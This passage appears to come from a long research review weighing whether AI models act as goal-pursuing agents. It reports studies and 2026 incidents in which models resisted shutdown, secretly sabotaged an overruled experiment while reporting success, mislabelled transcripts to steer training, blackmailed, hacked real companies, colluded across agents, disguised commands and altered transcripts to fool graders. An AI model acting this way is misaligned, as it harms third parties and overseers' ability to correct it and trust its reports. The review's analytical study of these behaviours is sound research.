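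A stricter test is whether models can build theories by introducing concepts that later mathematicians use. In February 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt saw little sign that models were doing this on their own. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 groups of papers, and nothing comparable to frameworks such as motives or perfectoid spaces, which reorganized parts of geometry and number theory. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a field largely concerned with such frameworks.

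One reason to expect this weakness is that no program can check whether a definition is good. Models therefore get much less practice at choosing definitions and other preliminaries than at proving stated theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls that choosing good preliminaries was the difficult part of one of his best theorems, which takes only a few pages to prove once they are right.

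*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote. A proof gets shorter if its author proves each repeated piece once and then reuses it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, and mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. The gap suggests that the model is worse than people at noticing which pieces should be lemmas. But part of the gap probably comes from different purposes, because mathlib's contributors write for reuse, while OpenAI's model had to prove one theorem at a time.

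Very little human mathematics would pass the theory-building test. Most published papers, including many celebrated ones, prove theorems within existing frameworks. Gowers himself praises a 1981 result by Gluskin on how different two geometric spaces of the same dimension can be. Gluskin's beautiful and influential idea was to choose both spaces at random. Mathematicians had for decades used random choices to prove that objects exist, so a strict judge could call this an established method in a new setting.

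Gowers's own test is more moderate. A proof would convince him if it were as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That solution greatly improved on the previous bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought to try, and led to a flurry of further work.

The matrix multiplication result is the best candidate in the table. It lowers the bound on the exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25. Aaronson calls the approach completely different from earlier ones, and the argument takes only 13 pages. However, Xie found that part of the argument follows a template from another 2026 paper, which isn't cited. It is too early to know whether the method will lead to much further work, but Xie has already used one of the model's lemmas, from a different October paper, to prove a new theorem about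 circuits.

Surprise is an unreliable measure of originality, because a surprising idea may come from a paper the judge hasn't read. Gowers suggests testing weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature. A stronger test would be to train a model only on text from before 2016 and ask it to solve the cap-set problem. If it found the 2016 proof, it couldn't have copied it, although the training data would still include the earlier techniques that the proof uses.

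### The fitting account that survives

These results refute the simple form of the narrow account. Its supporters can again invoke Cunningham's exception, since each step of the unit distance construction may well be common in number theory papers. But the exception doesn't let us predict which breakdowns into familiar steps a model will find, and mathematicians had failed to find this one for 80 years.

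The broad account still holds, but it can be more specific. Pretraining gives a model techniques from every field. Reinforcement learning improves how it chooses among them, as it did in the small experiment where a model learned to combine string operations. Repeated attempts with a reliable checker then produce finished proofs, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If this account is right, models should do best when the parts of a solution already exist and a program can check the result, and worse when the main difficulty is choosing a definition or a question. The account would be wrong if a model trained mainly on checkable problems produced a theory that mathematicians adopted because it helped them understand their subject.

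People who think that models have general intelligence can accept all of this and reply that by general intelligence they mostly mean choosing well among techniques from every field. The two accounts now predict nearly the same results within mathematics, but they still differ on how much of the ability will carry over to work that no program can check.

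## Staged tests of self-preservation and goal pursuit

Proving theorems gives a model little opportunity to protect itself or break rules, so the mathematical results are weak evidence for or against the agency account. Researchers test that account by giving a model a task, some tools and a fictional situation in which avoiding shutdown or breaking a rule would help, then counting how often it does so. The rate alone, say 40%, is weak evidence of agency, because a model pursuing goals and one imitating dramatic stories could both produce it. Researchers learn more by changing one factor, such as what the model stands to gain, and checking whether the rate changes.

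### Blackmail and sabotage in fictional companies

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from various developers in a study called "Agentic Misalignment". Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals."

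*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result is evidence of what models may do under these conditions, but not of how often they would do it if they had an honest option.

Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). This is the persona theory's explanation, that the model was playing a familiar character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct the behavior, including writing stories in which AI characters in similar situations choose differently and explain their reasons.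 The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original test.

This success supports the persona theory, because if models learned the behavior from stories, other stories should be able to remove it. But the new stories resembled the test, so a model could score zero by learning how to behave in that kind of scene without behaving differently elsewhere.

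*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports several failures in other scenes. In one, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company, and the project leader had overruled its objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, for example by making the experiment ineffective and reporting that it had succeeded. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team.

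With only 20 runs per model, Gemini's true rate of secret interference could be from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody searched for that model's weak points.

### Winning at chess and avoiding shutdown

Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, ran the chess test described earlier, in which a model must beat a very strong program and can alter the record of the game. Summerfield and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Palisade also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, but they may just have been bad moves. The models were more likely to cheat after being told that they couldn't win by normal play, which may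 have acted as a hint for some of them. Training that rewarded recorded wins could also produce this behavior, so the result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

Palisade's shutdown test is more informative because researchers have varied it. Thirteen models worked through a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

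Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. The test used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
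| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| No priority instruction, but shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The last version is the first of the four tests that could distinguish a useful step in one task from a lasting goal. Resistance stopped once the task was finished, as expected if the models had resisted only to finish it. The warning about replacement should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival, but it made no difference. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

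Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. People still disagree about what this implies. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence describes. On this view, the clearer instruction merely outweighed the model's reason to avoid shutdown, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might be useful. Another participant distinguished this narrow kind of convergence from a general one, in which training makes a model preserve itself whatever its task. The first commenter replied that a model only has to think harder to notice that staying on helps with most tasks.

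Both are right about the evidence they cite. The tests support Omohundro's basic argument, because models resisted shutdown when it would interrupt their work. They don't support general self-preservation, which would have led models to resist even after the work was done. Longer training might turn the first kind of resistance into the second, but that is a prediction, and these tests used short tasks.

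In University of California research on "peer preservation", models also acted to save other models from shutdown (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that models may be copying people, who protect loved ones and even strangers. This behavior fits imitation better than instrumental convergence, because a model with a goal of its own has little reason to save another model unless it can use that model's help.

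### Labels chosen for their consequences

Lynch and colleagues' best evidence for the agency account comes from a much simpler test. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for instance because following it would have helped to monitor citizens. Other models had to label whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

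In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behavior in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt said that developers would use the "compliant" label this way instead, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effect on training.

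The definition of compliance was vague enough that a refusal could be defended as complying with a higher rule. Under a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%. In most of its other attempts it gave no valid label, usually because it refused to choose one. When Lynch and colleagues kept the vague definition but added an option to decline, Claude models mostly declined, but still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts.

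The models chose an action for its consequences, which is what the agency account means by pursuing a goal. They were protecting values they shared from change, a goal that theorists of instrumental convergence expected. But the persona theory explains where the goal came from. Anthropic trains Claude to be a conscientious character, and such a character might well object to punishing an ethical refusal. Models from other companies made this mistake in at most 14.4% of attempts, though the transcripts all concerned values that Claude models tend to defend. Each attempt was a single question, so the test can't show whether a model would keep working towards the same goal in its next task.

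### Consistent preferences and random failures

Agents in the strong sense have consistent goals, unlike Omohundro's traveler, whose preferences among three cities run in a circle. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

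If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each outcome an average value $m$ and a variance $v$. By their formula, a model should choose outcome $A$ over outcome $B$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve to a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $A$ about 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest value more than 60% of the time.

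Some of the preferences bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models gave lower values to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. Regardless of size, models moderately favored outcomes that gave an AI power without force. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, contrary to what we would expect if greater ability led models to favor domination.

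These results count against the idea that a model just repeats unconnected opinions from its training text, but they are weaker evidence of agency. A price list also ranks things without cycles but doesn't pursue anything, and a model that imitated one sensible person would give consistent answers too. Larger models had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the reason, an explanation consistent with the broad fitting account.

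Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency in what models do when they fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled one should fail differently each time. To separate the two, they ran each model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

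The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and the variance measures how widely its results scatter around their average. Suppose an agent is meant to heat a room to 20 degrees. If every run ends at 24, the bias is 4, the variance is 0, and the agent behaves as if it wanted 24. If half the runs end at 16 and half at 24, the average is correct, so the bias is 0, but the variance is 16. If half end at 22 and half at 26, the squared bias is 16 and the variance is 4. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the variance's share of the sum of squared bias and variance, which is 0%, 100% and 20% in these three cases.

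They used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and to software tasks, and tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its errors. Even on the same question, longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about as many were right, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones.

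Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is reasonable for tasks like theirs, but error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and the variance from 0.30 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%, although both have shrunk. Random failures also don't show that a system has no goal, since an archer who aims at the center of a target still scatters arrows around it.

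The two studies are compatible, because short choices between two options resemble the easy questions on which larger models became more consistent. Neither study tests what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks involved little of this problem, and they worry that systematic errors would dominate when training objectives are poorly specified.

### Misbehavior that spreads from training

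Researchers can deliberately give a model a bad objective and see what it learns. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model trained to write flawed code began to say that AIs should enslave humans. After training on 6,000 examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. For GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

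Their most useful control kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code, for example for teaching. Training on these examples didn't have a similar effect. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. The persona theory explains this well. An assistant who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, but supplying it to a teacher on request doesn't suggest malice. The agency account offers no comparable explanation, because praising slavery doesn't help a model write flawed code or achieve anything else. Betley and colleagues also describe the harmful behavior as not directed at a goal.

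Other work has begun to explain why training produces the malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to do only the harmful task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. The broad fitting account needs this kind of detail to make predictions, but the explanation came after the original result, which surveyed experts had failed to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations before the harmful training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so part of the pattern was already in the model.

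Reward hacking can have a similar effect without any deliberately harmful examples. In 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research reported that models trained with reinforcement learning began to misbehave in other ways after they learned to cheat. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Zvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, admits this sounds insane but argues that it works by separating the act from the kind of character who would normally do it.

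A larger experiment gave a result that the persona theory explains less easily. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to steal the answers, even after it had described those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But when a test had no clear grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought rewards beyond its current task.

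A malicious character should also have acted maliciously without a grader. This model behaved more like an agent with a narrow goal, which it pursued past many obstacles and dropped when the task was over. That behavior fits the agency account's definition, but not the prediction that a capable agent will protect itself in general. A goal that ends with the task gives the model no reason to keep running afterwards, just as Gallow's milk-delivering AI had no reason to gather resources.

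### Role play and awareness of being tested

The most common criticism of staged tests, based on the persona theory, is that the model is only playing the part its script suggests. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examines the prompts behind two famous cases. In one, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to trick a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The researchers had told it to hire a human, suggested where, and given it a false name. In the other, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid replacement. Its instructions were to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters", and a planted email had explained how it could copy itself.

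Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compare such studies to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed by individual feats, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement ended when one of them analyzed recordings of every session and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues want tests of AI to have the controls that the ape studies lacked. As a control for a shutdown test, for example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better, which might make it waver. If it wavers as often as a model told both to finish a task and to shut down, the shutdown test has measured only how models handle conflicting instructions.

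This criticism is right about the early cases, and Google DeepMind's controls show how much it can explain. It applies less to the labeling test, where the prompts were nearly identical except for the stated consequences. It also doesn't make the behavior harmless. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster doesn't behave like one at home, but Melanie Mitchell, who shares the doubts about survival instincts, told Quanta Magazine that a role-playing system with access to a bank account could still cause a catastrophe.

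In the same article, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system can care about survival only if its existence depends on what it does, as a cell's does. He may be right, but a model can avoid shutdown to finish a task without caring about anything.

A second reply is that similar behavior occurs outside staged tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A list of known cases isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

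Test recognition could also distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the situation as a puzzle in which breaking the rules is the intended solution. In Google DeepMind's first version, a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's noncompliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to detect an effect, and a model can also recognize a test without writing that it does.

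Good behavior in a test is therefore weak reassurance. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that their cheating model was misaligned. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its checks before release did not reveal the misbehavior later seen in real security incidents.

### Ability or training

Supporters of the agency account tend to expect misbehavior to come from ability, in which case stronger models should misbehave more. If it comes from how developers trained a model, equally strong models could differ widely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compares how often models tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill. Every model sometimes tried to cheat unprompted, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with ability. AISI attributes the differences largely to training methods. The highest rate was GPT-5.4's 14.1%, according to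 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's figures are minimums, because its automatic monitor can miss cases.

Models from the same company can also differ widely. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment in 13 of 20 runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 2.

These comparisons don't settle the matter. A strong model can solve more tasks honestly, so it may cheat rarely overall but still cheat when honest methods fail. Tasks with no permitted solution would reveal this, and Anthropic has added one to its tests. The companies with the strongest models may also put more effort into training against cheating. In Palisade's 2025 shutdown test, the three most capable models resisted shutdown most.

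Models that often misbehave in one way also don't necessarily misbehave in another. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Grok 4.3 interfered with the experiment in only 3 of 20 runs. In another scenario, where a company founder wanted help hiding evidence of fraud, it tampered with the records in 19 of 20. Grok did what its user wanted in both, which looked like good behavior in the first test and bad behavior in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and never tampered with the records. A single tendency to misbehave that grew with ability would not produce this pattern.

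Qi and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct evidence, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version never attacked outside systems, but the version trained on flawed tasks did. The extra training may have improved the model's skills somewhat, but greater skill alone would not explain why it misbehaved mainly where a grader might reward it.

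## Reported escapes from test environments

In 2026 several companies reported that models taking hacking tests had broken into other organizations' computers. In one respect these incidents are better evidence than a staged test, because the computers were real and nobody had written a story that led up to the break-in. But the incidents had no control group, and most of the facts come from the companies whose models broke in.

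The incidents described as escapes are of two kinds. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a configuration mistake, although their instructions described a simulation without it. Anthropic's cases are therefore better evidence of what models do when there are signs that their targets are real than of whether models will break out of confinement.

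### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in was the work of two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never planned to release. Both were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve secret data. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters that block such work in its products.

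Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) lists critics' questions that this first statement left unanswered, including what the models had accessed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to know whether the two models had colluded. He then joined two METR staff members who spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

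According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and used four accounts at other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

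In July OpenAI said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions. METR's team concluded that they mainly wanted information about the grader. The agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR's team had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions, so most agents probably had both motives.

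The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how a model had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. Instead, many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. A model that had only learned to submit correct flags would have stopped. The agents' behavior is easier to predict if we assume, as the agency account does, that they wanted to pass and had a false belief about the rules.

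### Claude models on the real internet

On July 30, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis. The four incidents comprised seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and none of the prompts specified which systems they were allowed to attack.

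| Model | What it reached | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside party's system, including one person's personal information | Its target had become unreachable, and its attempts to quit had failed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company's user data, some of which it altered or deleted | The company had almost the same name as the fictional target |
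| Internal research model | One outside party's system | Its target had shut down, and it took nearby systems for part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | It expected the fictional target to install the software |

In July Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew this claim in September because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

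The evidence against Mythos 5's stated belief is fairly strong. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing malicious software. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

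Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It took some action against the company in 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the company was years old made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero.

The internal research model eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying in July that recognizing a real target and stopping unprompted was the behavior it most wanted to see. Later analysis suggested this was luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays from the same point.

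Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in interpreting the evidence. It found no attempts to conceal their actions and no goals beyond the assigned exercises.

Other cases have received less analysis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this was neither a breakout nor a simulation connected by mistake. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

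### Useful steps and rewarded habits

On the agency reading, the models sought access because it would help them finish the task. The clearest example is Mythos 5. To publish its software it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Hacking exercises rarely reward a model for acquiring money, so the search makes most sense as part of a plan. Mythos 5 later found a free email service and published the software without paying for a number.

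The function-fitting explanation is that training rewarded high scores, and the models generalized from the methods that had earned them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples from training. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software package without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and received a high reward for submitting the copy. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It had also trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, two traits that stood out in the attack.

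To test the link to training more directly, Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the OpenAI incident, with a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

Training also helps to explain why Mythos 5 did worse than other Claude models. Anthropic had prepared exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that it couldn't complete a task. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers this a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

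These results don't fit a simple link between ability and misbehavior. In simulated hacking tests with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the more capable Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behavior. The models also correctly believed that the environments were simulated.

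The two readings are compatible. The agency reading helps predict an agent's next move within a run, such as looking for money when it needs a phone number, while the fitting reading helps predict which changes to training will make such plans more or less common. In this case, the broad fitting account became useful for that second prediction only after researchers had identified what the training rewarded.

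The results show limits to how strongly the models pursued their goals. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. We would expect this from any system that tries another approach when the first is blocked. But when Anthropic gave its research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, and attacked outside systems only after its first attempt to quit had failed.

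OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The models may have learned to keep trying only in settings where nothing indicated that stopping was acceptable, since a model determined to get the flag by any means would not have been so easy to stop.

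### Score-seeking and forecasts of takeover

The OpenAI incident started an argument in July about whether "score-seeking" makes an AI takeover more likely. A score-seeker does whatever it expects will get it a high score, whether or not its developers would approve.

Some skeptics replied that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards, so the incident was not evidence of how well developers can align a model. The missing safeguards are a good reason not to expect the same behavior from a product that has them. But reducing a model's refusals for a hacking exercise does not instruct it to attack an unrelated company. ExploitGym's instructions permitted the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents wrote at length about how to get around this restriction.

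The agents tried many different ways to reach the same result. This makes the incident unlike the ordinary malfunctions to which others compared it, such as a car swerving because of a bent part, since the bent part would not make the car look for another road when one is closed.

The argument for takeover is that people control the graders, so a sufficiently capable score-seeker could secure its score by taking control of the grader and preventing anyone from correcting it. In some early attempts of this kind, OpenAI's agents tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, interfere with the grading and alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined contained commands the agents had disguised, though these were all small tests. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore doesn't extend to OpenAI's models. Where the agents gave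 reasons for altering transcripts, they always wanted to fool the automated grader, not people.

The argument is weak where it moves from seeking one score to seeking permanent control. A model that seeks only a high score on its current task has no reason to control the grader once the task is over. The forecast of takeover requires a model that also seeks high scores on future tasks or tries to protect a past score indefinitely. The reward-seeking Claude model described earlier showed no sign of doing either.

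Some of OpenAI's agents, however, gave up their own chances of passing to help others, so the agents were not simple score-seekers. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. An agent that pursues only its own score will refuse, but one that counts every agent's score will accept, because the group loses 0.02 expected passes and gains three.

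METR's team found agents that reasoned roughly like the second. Several ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, to learn about the grader or the test environment. One with a large remaining budget agreed to finish early after others urged it to, writing that its own utility was "maybe already near zero." But another copy of the same model gave more weight to its own score, and removed one of its experiments at the last minute because the experiment might have made it fail.

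Cooperation of this kind could make score-seeking more dangerous, because a group can keep a project going after each member's run ends. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others. However, agents that volunteer to end their own runs are poor evidence of a general drive to survive.

Imitation and obedience also contributed. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Nearly all these agents had the same parameters, so the differences in their behavior must have come from what they had read and from chance. Janus's simulator account predicts this dependence on the preceding text, and OpenAI's training in collaboration would increase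 it.

### Which claim about power the incidents support

The incidents are clear evidence for the weakest of the three claims about seeking power, that a model will seek access when doing so helps with its task. They are also the first evidence that models will do this against real companies. Omohundro's basic argument predicted this behavior, but the models' response to a permitted exit suggests that training can weaken the tendency.

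The evidence for a persistent goal is much weaker. No agent in these incidents received a new, unrelated task in which it could have pursued its old aim. OpenAI's agents did help others that had different tasks, but the same grader scored all of them. Their aim persisted in the shared messages, and new agents adopted it after reading those messages. The agent that directed hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once a search there found nothing useful for the test. We would expect this if the search was only a means to another goal, but the agent's run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

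OpenAI observed that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that "might be instrumentally useful to the collective." This is the closest thing in the published reports to a general drive for power. METR's AI system found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But the agents were trying to defeat a grader they didn't understand, and almost any access might have helped. Better evidence of a drive for power would be agents taking access they knew was useless to them, and none of the published reports describes this.

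### What selective disclosure hides

We can't use these reports to calculate how often models escape. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with serious break-ins, or about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so we can learn very little from this figure about a model that has one. Anthropic has not published the number we would need for a useful rate, which is the number of runs in which a model had a task it couldn't complete and a way to reach real systems. The rate would be 35% if there were 20 such runs and 0.035% if there were 20,000.

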